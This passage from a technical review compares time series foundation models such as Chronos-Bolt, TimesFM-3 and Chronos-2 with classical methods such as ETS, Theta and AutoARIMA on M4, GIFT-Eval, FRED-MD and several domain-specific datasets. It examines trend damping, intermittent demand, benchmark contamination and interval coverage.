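If the trend and remainder together have a variance of 100 and the remainder alone has a variance of 13, the trend strength is 0.87. Values near 1 are common in economic and financial series, according to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026). A series that slowly wanders up and down also has a strong trend by this definition, even without a steady slope. The exchange rates in Cherif's data have a trend strength of 0.994, although no method could forecast them well.

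Cherif tested small versions of Chronos and Chronos-Bolt against four classical methods on 36 series from 19 public datasets. Each model or method forecast every series from eight origins, for 1,728 forecasts in all. The table splits the series at the median trend strength, 0.816, and shows MASE.

| Method | Weak trend | Strong trend | Chronos-Bolt's lead, weak | Chronos-Bolt's lead, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
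| Chronos-Bolt | 0.982 | 1.393 | – | – |
| Theta | 1.183 | 1.491 | 17% | 7% |
| ETS | 1.671 | 1.641 | 41% | 15% |
| Seasonal naive | 1.134 | 1.744 | 13% | 20% |

Chronos-Bolt clearly beats ETS on series with weak trends. Its average error is also lower on series with strong trends, but that difference is not statistically significant, so Cherif calls it a tie. With only 18 series in each group, a real lead of 15% could easily go undetected.

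The ETS version in this test always includes a trend, which makes it less accurate on series that have none. AutoETS, the version used in most M4 comparisons, can leave the trend out or flatten it. ETS also has a MASE of 6.9 and 5.7 on two datasets, which probably account for much of its poor average on weak trends.

*It's TIME* (2026) tested 12 foundation models, and most had a larger gain over seasonal naive on strongly trending series than on weakly trending ones. Seasonal naive ignores trends, so it falls further behind when they are strong. In Cherif's results, Chronos-Bolt's lead over seasonal naive also grows with trend strength, but its lead over ETS and Theta shrinks.

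### How much of a slope do the models follow?

To find out why, Cherif simulated noisy series with known trends and divided the slope of each 24-step forecast by the true slope. A ratio of 1 means the forecast follows the trend exactly, and 0 means it is flat.

| True trend | ETS | Theta | Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.02 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Growth that levels off | 1.34 | 1.16 | 0.49 |
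| Exponential growth | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Chronos-Bolt's forecasts reproduce only 80% of a linear slope and 36% of an exponential one. This damping improves accuracy when an apparent trend is noise or is about to end. Theta damps linear trends even more, and it won the M3 competition.

The forecast error depends on the shape of the trend. Suppose a monthly series has reached 200 after ten years and then rises by either 2 a month or 1% a month over an 18-month horizon, as in M4. The table shows results assuming no noise and a forecast that captures 80% of the linear rise or 36% of the exponential one.

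| | Straight line | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|
| True value in month 18 | 236.0 | 239.2 |
| Forecast for month 18 | 228.8 | 214.1 |
| Average error over 18 months | 3.8 | 12.9 |
| MASE denominator | 24.0 | 13.9 |
| MASE | 0.16 | 0.93 |

For the straight line, the forecast falls behind by another 0.4 each month, so the average error is 0.4 × 9.5 = 3.8. MASE divides this error by 24, the difference between values a year apart, which gives 0.16. A line rising by 20 a month would also give a MASE of 0.16 because the steepness cancels out.

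The error is much larger in the exponential case because the model captures less of the growth, and because slower past growth makes the MASE denominator smaller. The resulting MASE of 0.93 is as large as TimesFM-3's average error on the M4 sample, so losses of this size cannot be typical there.

Newer models may do better on straight lines. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Chronos-2 continues a noiseless line almost exactly. On exponential growth, the true values changed 1.9 times as much from step to step as the forecasts did, but Chronos-2's error was still only 37% of the error from repeating the last value.

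One likely cause is the loss used in training. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* that models trained on squared error or quantile loss forecast closer to the mean or median when the future is uncertain. If six in ten similar series level off and four keep rising, the median forecast is flat. A flat forecast helps reduce the average error but misses every trend that continues.

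The loss cannot fully explain this, because the original Chronos uses neither loss and also forecasts exponential trends poorly. Ansari and colleagues suggest that its training data contained too few such trends, and that users could take logarithms of the series before forecasting. Training data also matter for Chronos-2. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained it further on exponential series, its percentage error on them fell by more than half.

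TimesFM-3, which Cherif did not test, removes a straight-line trend from strongly trending series before forecasting. On the simulated series with upward drift, it came within about 2% of AutoARIMA once it had 96 values.

### Does this explain the near-tie on M4?

Ebrahim and colleagues calculated trend strength from the last 96 values of each history in a sample of 1,000 monthly M4 series, and the median was 0.87. More than half of the series would therefore fall into Cherif's strong-trend group, where Chronos-Bolt has no clear lead over ETS. This is consistent with the results on the M4 sample, where Chronos-Bolt and AutoETS both have an OWA of 0.900.

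The simulation results are harder to reconcile with M4. AutoARIMA won clearly on simulated seasonal series with four or more yearly cycles. The sampled M4 series have a median of 281 months of history, or 23 yearly cycles, yet TimesFM-3 has a 1% lower MASE than AutoARIMA on them. Ebrahim and colleagues point out that real series mix trend, seasonality and noise in proportions that the simulation does not reproduce. For example, the simulated series have a median trend strength of only 0.63. A model's large strengths and weaknesses on pure cases could partly cancel out in such mixtures.

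The researchers tested whether results on the simulated series could predict the winner on individual M4 series. They described each series by four features: how predictable it is, how strong its trend is, how strong its seasonality is, and how closely each change resembles the one before. For each M4 series, they found the ten most similar simulated series and predicted that TimesFM-3's error relative to AutoARIMA's would be the same as on those ten.

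The prediction failed, with a rank correlation of 0.06 with the actual results (95% interval −0.005 to 0.125), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Predicting the same result for every series would have worked just as well. Trends and seasons therefore plausibly explain the average result, but a user can't rely on them to choose a method for a particular M4 series.

Chance partly determines which side wins. Even among simulated series generated by a single known process, series length and the process's settings explained at most 23% of the variation in which method did better. Cherif's rule of choosing a method by trend strength did no better than always using Chronos when tested on datasets that weren't used to build the rule.

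Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) also had trouble finding a simple rule in *SynForecast*. They compared zero-shot M4 forecasts from a small neural network pretrained on synthetic series with forecasts from the same network trained on M4 histories. On daily, monthly and quarterly data, the pretrained network's errors were 26% to 34% lower with the shortest histories but higher with full ones. None of the measures they tried predicted where the advantage would switch, whether the number of observations, the number of seasonal cycles or the length of the history relative to the horizon. For example, it switched after about 4 seasonal cycles on weekly data and 45 on daily data.

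On hourly data, the pretrained network lost at every length. Sprangers and colleagues traced the failure to synthetic training data without daily cycles. Adding daily cycles to that data cut the zero-shot error by 43% to 63%. Whether the training data contained similar patterns may therefore matter more than the properties of a series alone. The network had fewer than 200,000 parameters, so the result may not carry over to models the size of Chronos or TimesFM.

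Features may still help in choosing a method despite these failures. FFORMA, which has the best score on the M4 sample, uses features, but it learned how to use them from thousands of M4 series instead of simulated ones. A similar system that included TimesFM-3 might detect differences that matching to simulations missed.

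## Do the M4 results hold on other collections of series?

On M4's monthly series, current foundation models do better than Theta and AutoETS, about as well as AutoARIMA and a simple combination, and worse than the best competition entries. Other collections contain kinds of series that M4 lacks. On some of these collections, the gap between foundation models and classical methods is much larger, but which group does better varies by collection.

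### How M4 differs from other data

M4 is a random sample of a larger database, so its results should hold for the rest of that database. Whether they hold elsewhere depends on how closely the other data resemble M4. Most M4 series are monthly, quarterly or yearly, and they come largely from business and economics and tend to have strong trends. Some forecasting researchers have still treated M4 as representative of real-world data and judged older collections against it. *The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) relays a more cautious proposal that organisers define the population they sample from and state how far their findings generalise.

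Forecasters at Google wrote in *The M4 Forecasting Competition* that M4 differed in some ways from the problems they work on, and they compared its data with data from a web-traffic competition held at the same time. Goktas, Riaño-Briceño and colleagues (2026), in *TempusBench*, call M3 and M4 outdated and object that many such datasets lack basic information, such as what each variable is. Age matters mostly because models are more likely to have been trained on older data. The missing information makes the datasets less like forecasting in practice, where a company predicting its own sales knows the dates and can allow for holidays.

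The clearest gap in M4 is intermittent demand, meaning sales series with many zeros. *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021) describes such series as a significant difference between M5, the retail competition that followed M4, and its predecessors. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues, which method looked best on such series depended on the error measure. The table shows the range over the four series lengths. RMSSE is the squared-error counterpart of MASE.

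| Forecast | MASE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.668–0.718 | 0.785–0.825 |
| TimesFM-3, median | 0.683–0.780 | 0.774–0.806 |
| TimesFM-3, mean of its nine quantiles | 0.915–1.002 | 0.694–0.760 |
| Mean of the history | 0.924–0.975 | 0.692–0.744 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.924–0.996 | 0.698–0.765 |

A good M4 score is little evidence of how well a model forecasts products that sell only occasionally. If a product sells in three weeks out of ten, its median weekly sales are zero. A median forecast therefore scores well on absolute error, but a shop that ordered by it would keep running out of stock. On simulated sales of this kind, averaging TimesFM-3's nine quantiles removes the bias and brings its squared error level with that of the simple methods. Even its quantile loss is slightly worse than that of a forecast made from the quantiles of past sales. The simulated sales had no pattern over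 time, which is the best case for simple methods, so real shop data could favour TimesFM-3 more.

### Broad benchmarks

Jain and Sen report that TimesFM-3 ranks first on three benchmarks, GIFT-Eval, fev-bench and TIME, for both point and quantile forecasts. GIFT-Eval mixes series recorded at intervals from seconds to years, while fev-bench emphasises tasks with covariates, which are additional inputs such as planned promotions. The rankings include only pretrained models, so they do not show how far TimesFM-3 is ahead of statistical methods.

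To put GIFT-Eval and M4 results on a common scale, the table shows each method's MASE divided by that of seasonal naive. The M4 column uses Ebrahim and colleagues' sample of 1,000 monthly series. The GIFT-Eval column uses the overall scores from *Morpheus-2.0*, except for Chronos-Bolt, whose overall score comes from Ansari and colleagues.

| Method | M4 monthly | GIFT-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.711 | 0.667 |
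| Chronos-2 | 0.702 | 0.698 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.706 | 0.705 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.743 | 0.808 |
| AutoARIMA | 0.719 | – |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 0.711 | – |

The two columns average over series in different ways, so small differences between them mean little. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 beat seasonal naive by about 30% on both collections, and TimesFM-3 does only a little better on GIFT-Eval than on M4. On M4, AutoARIMA and the combination beat seasonal naive by almost as much. The foundation models could have a much larger lead over statistical methods on GIFT-Eval only if the statistical methods did worse there than on M4.

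There are good reasons to expect statistical methods to be at a disadvantage on GIFT-Eval. Many of its series have both a daily and a weekly cycle, and the usual automatic methods can represent only one. The benchmark also limits history and running time, which holds these methods back. Suppose AutoARIMA would score 0.72 on each of the 97 tasks but ran out of time on 30 (an invented number). Those 30 would receive seasonal naive's score, which is exactly 1, and AutoARIMA's overall score would rise from 0.72 to 0.80.

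Contamination could also inflate the foundation models' scores. Goktas and colleagues seem to overstate the problem when they say that every foundation model on GIFT-Eval except Moirai-2.0 trained on test data. Chen and Wang found that the benchmark's files for Moirai-2.0, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 all report no leakage of test data. However, Moirai-2.0's documentation lists earlier parts of the same series as training data, and Chronos-2 has a similar overlap. Chen and Wang also point out that the no-leakage reports are no substitute for an independent audit.

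Goktas and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by collecting 73 datasets that they say are in no open foundation model's training corpus. They compared 53 models and used an automated search to tune each conventional method's settings on earlier stretches of the data, which addresses the complaint that researchers leave their baselines untuned. The table shows how often each method had a lower MASE than its rivals on tasks with a single series and no covariates.

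| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| TiRex | 75.1% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 73.4% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 69.6% |
| Chronos-2 | 66.8% |
| N-BEATS (trained on each task) | 53.1% |
| ARIMA | 42.1% |
| Exponential smoothing | 42.1% |
| Seasonal naive | 29.7% |
| Theta | 21.9% |

The foundation models win clearly here, but win rates do not measure the size of the advantage. Some of the scores also suggest faulty setups. Theta does worse than seasonal naive, although its error was 23% lower on the M4 sample. The foundation model Sundial wins only 3.1% of its comparisons, a lower share than any naive rule. The comparison also lacks a combination of statistical methods.

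On the benchmark's tasks with covariates, ARIMA's win rate is 57.0% and Chronos-2's is 79.3%, both higher than in the table, while TiRex's is lower, at 67.5%. The changes are only a rough guide because the tasks and the set of models compared differ, but they suggest that ARIMA, too, benefits from covariates, and that a test using covariates such as promotions or weather should give them to both classical and pretrained models.

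### Economic data from after training

The most direct check of the M4 result uses similar data from a later period. Ebrahim and colleagues used FRED-MD, a monthly database of 126 US economic indicators, and kept the 101 series that are complete from 1990 to June 2026. Each method received the 240 months up to December 2024 and forecast the next 18, the same horizon M4 uses for monthly series.

| Method | Mean MASE | Median MASE | Quantile loss | Coverage of 80% intervals |
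|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoARIMA | 0.540 | 0.411 | 0.241 | 91.3% |
| TiRex | 0.556 | 0.439 | 0.229 | 86.4% |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 0.556 | 0.445 | 0.250 | 88.0% |
| AutoETS | 0.572 | 0.455 | 0.262 | 90.8% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.582 | 0.505 | 0.238 | 88.7% |
| Chronos-2 | 0.593 | 0.424 | 0.245 | 79.8% |
| Theta | 0.602 | 0.479 | 0.270 | 84.3% |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.607 | 0.426 | 0.242 | 83.8% |
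| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.608 | 0.404 | 0.254 | 85.0% |
| Seasonal naive | 0.896 | 0.664 | 0.381 | 91.1% |

TimesFM-3's mean error is 12% higher than AutoARIMA's, but its median error is only 4% higher. A few large misses account for most of the gap. When short-term interest rates fell in 2024, for example, TimesFM-3 forecast that they would fall much further than they did. TimesFM-2.5 has the lowest median error and the second-highest mean error.

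Seasonal naive is the only statistical method that TimesFM-3 differs from significantly, and TimesFM-3 beats it. The test is weak, however. By the Nemenyi formula, with ten methods and 101 series, two methods' average ranks must be about 1.35 places apart to differ significantly. The series also come from one economy and one 18-month period, so a surprise in interest rates affects many of them at once, and they carry less information than 101 unrelated series would.

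Google says TimesFM-3's real training data end before the test period, but the model was released after it. The other foundation models all came out before November 2025, so the last eight months of the test are a stricter check for them. Over those months, AutoARIMA again has the lowest error, at 0.722, followed by TiRex at 0.746. TimesFM-3 scores 0.857, worse than every method except seasonal naive.

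These results fit the M4 finding that foundation models and AutoARIMA are close on monthly economic data. They do not support the idea that TimesFM-3 is slightly ahead. TimesFM-3 also does not repeat its significant wins over Theta and AutoETS on M4, although a test this small could easily miss such differences.

### A test on seven groups of recent series

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, covered a wider range of subjects. They collected Wikipedia page views, weather and air quality estimates for many cities, electricity data from Denmark, and exchange rates from the European Central Bank. The weather and air quality figures are computer reconstructions, not station readings, so they are smoother than direct measurements. All forecasts start on 1 January 2026, with horizons of 14 days, 13 weeks, 8 months and 48 hours. They ran four statistical methods,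 three machine-learning methods trained on each group, and six foundation models. The table shows the lowest MASE on each side.

| Group | Series | Statistical | Foundation model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, daily | 500 | 0.928 (AutoARIMA) | 0.689 (TimesFM-3) | −26% |
| Wikipedia, weekly | 500 | 1.499 (Theta) | 1.073 (TimesFM-3) | −28% |
| Wikipedia, monthly | 500 | 0.746 (Theta) | 0.620 (Chronos-2) | −17% |
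| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.191 (AutoARIMA) | 1.043 (Chronos-2) | −12% |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 1.024 (AutoARIMA) | 0.895 (Chronos-2) | −13% |
| Electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.045 (Theta) | 1.155 (Chronos-2) | +11% |
| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.405 (seasonal naive) | 2.390 (Chronos-2) | −1% |

Picking the best of six models after seeing the results gives a more flattering score than picking the best of four, but this hardly matters for the first five groups, because even the weakest foundation model beats the best statistical method in each of them. These leads are far larger than any lead TimesFM-3 had over AutoARIMA on M4's full monthly histories.

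The two exceptions are weaker evidence. Theta has the best average rank on electricity, but it is not significantly different from the leading foundation models. All 46 series come from one country's grid, and the 48-hour forecast period begins on New Year's Day, when demand is unusual. On exchange rates, there are no significant differences between any of the 13 methods. This is consistent with long experience that no method reliably beats using the last known rate as the forecast.

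Google released TimesFM-3 eight months into the test period, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi say that all six foundation models came out before it. The model's listed Wikipedia data end well before 2026, so it probably did not train on the test values. This doubt does not apply to the other five models, which also win in the first five groups.

A model can still benefit from training on earlier data of the same kind. Wikipedia page views make up most of TimesFM's real training data, and the foundation models' leads are largest on Wikipedia. To isolate this effect, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six foundation models against one another on each series. The TimesFM models rank 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on Wikipedia but only 0.09 better on the other subjects. Because all the models forecast the same series, the difficulty of those series cannot explain why the gap is larger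 on Wikipedia.

The effect is small compared with the lead over statistical methods. On the daily page views, Chronos-2's error is 21% below AutoARIMA's, and TimesFM-3's is 26% below. Familiarity would explain more of the lead if the Chronos models had also trained on page views. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tried two other explanations, the strength of the seasonal pattern and the randomness of the series, but neither matched the order of the groups. Seven groups would have been too few to establish such a link anyway.

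Sudden jumps in web traffic probably also put the statistical methods at a disadvantage. A death or a film release can multiply a page's views overnight. AutoETS handled these jumps so badly that its quantile loss reached about $10^{14}$ on two of the three Wikipedia groups, and it gave negative quantiles for page views, which cannot be negative. Taking logarithms first, a common step with such data, might have prevented this. M4's economic series seldom jump this way, which is one reason to expect a smaller gap between the pretrained models and the statistical methods there.

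The foundation models' intervals were too narrow, as TimesFM-3's were on M4. Averaged over the seven groups, TimesFM-3's 80% intervals contained 74% of the true values and Moirai-2.0's 71%. AutoARIMA's contained 85% and Theta's 89%. But the foundation models usually had the lower quantile loss, because the statistical methods' intervals were often far too wide. Even on electricity, where Theta had the lower MASE, TimesFM-3's quantile loss was slightly lower (0.294 against 0.298).

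### Cloud computing, road traffic, power and share prices

Studies limited to one subject area can reach opposite conclusions because they set up the comparison differently. Toner and colleagues forecast requests to Huawei's cloud computing service, recorded every five minutes at data centres in four regions of China. They compared six pretrained models with seasonal naive and a ridge regression fitted to each series. The table shows MASE for some of these methods, averaged over the four regions, at horizons of two and a half hours, eight hours and 28 hours.

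| Method | 30 steps | 96 steps | 336 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1.31 | 1.57 | 2.11 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.33 | 1.44 | 1.79 |
| VisionTS | 1.64 | 1.63 | 1.96 |
| Moirai (small) | 2.36 | 2.90 | 3.19 |
| Chronos (smallest version) | 2.47 | 3.91 | 4.96 |
| TimesFM | 2.68 | 4.24 | 5.03 |

Seasonal naive beats every foundation model in all 12 combinations of region and horizon. The regression beats Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM in all 12 but loses to VisionTS in five. VisionTS, which was pretrained on images instead of time series, does well because its forecasts are close to those of seasonal naive. In one region, the median correlation between the two is 0.9992. Some of the other models were unstable. For example, moving the context forward by one five-minute step could turn a sensible Moirai forecast into an erratic one.

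The foundation models had little history to work with. Each received 520 five-minute values, less than two daily cycles, while the regression trained on all the data recorded up to that point, almost 30 days by the end. Seasonal naive had the length of the daily cycle built in. The foundation models also date from 2024, and TimesFM and one other model in the study could use only 512 values. TimesFM-2.5 and TimesFM-3 could take in the entire record. The study therefore shows that early, short-context models failed on this kind of data, and current ones might do much better.

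*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) found the reverse. It tested six foundation models on three series: the number of vehicles passing a road junction in Romania each second over two hours, hourly electricity use in Poland over 17 months, and daily prices of an S&P 500 index fund. The table shows sMAPE.

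| Series | Steps ahead | Foundation model | ARIMA | Other simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | 10 | 17% (TimesFM, Chronos-2) | 22% | 32% (average of the context) |
| Road traffic | 1,800 | 28% (Chronos-2) | over 65% | over 35% (average of the context) |
| Electricity | 12 | 3.9% (Chronos-2, TiRex, Sundial) | 14% | 13% (average of the context) |
| Share prices | 1 | 0.80% (TiRex) | – | 0.79% (last value plus drift) |
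| Share prices | 252 | 8.34% (TiRex) | 9.68% | 9.74% (last value plus drift) |

ARIMA evidently missed the daily cycle in the Polish electricity data, where it did no better than a flat line at the average of recent values. Michael and colleagues used an ARIMA model of fixed form instead of AutoARIMA and did not include seasonal naive. In the Danish data above, Theta used a 24-hour cycle and did at least as well as the foundation models. Much of the foundation models' lead in Poland may therefore come from following the daily cycle.

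The methods are about equally accurate at forecasting share prices one day ahead, as expected. TiRex's 14% lower error a year ahead is more surprising. Michael and colleagues say that the traffic and electricity series are outside the known training data, but they do not say this of the share prices, which run from 1993 to 2025. Meyer and colleagues also showed that a model can reproduce a crash in the same index, the S&P 500, after learning it from other markets.

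The quality of the intervals varied more than the accuracy of the point forecasts. In traffic forecasts 1,800 seconds ahead, about 93% of the true values fell outside TimesFM's 80% intervals, although only 20% should have. TiRex and Chronos-2 stayed within six percentage points of the target at every traffic horizon.

### What carries over from M4

The near-tie between foundation models and good statistical methods also appears in the data that most resemble M4. On FRED-MD, which has monthly economic series with long histories, no method is clearly more accurate than AutoARIMA. The gap is larger on other subjects. Foundation models were 12% to 28% more accurate than the best statistical method on web traffic, weather and air quality, while the early versions had two to three times the error of seasonal naive on cloud data. As Hyndman warns, a single average over many subjects can hide this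 variation from a business that forecasts only one of them.

The baselines also rank differently on other collections. On M4's monthly series, Theta was the weakest of the three automatic methods, but it beat AutoARIMA in four of Moghadasi and Ghaderi's seven groups. Seasonal naive was far behind on M4, where most series have strong trends, but it was the best method at the two longer horizons on the cloud data, which repeat from day to day. A baseline chosen because it did well on M4 could therefore be a weak comparison elsewhere.

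Of the M4 results, the value of combining methods has been tested least on other collections. The FRED-MD test includes a combination of statistical methods, which matched TiRex, but the studies of web traffic, weather, cloud computing, road traffic and power do not. On M4's monthly series, averaging three methods lowered the MASE by only 1% compared with AutoARIMA alone. A gain of that size would not bring classical methods level with the pretrained models on Wikipedia or weather data, but it could change the ranking where their scores are close.
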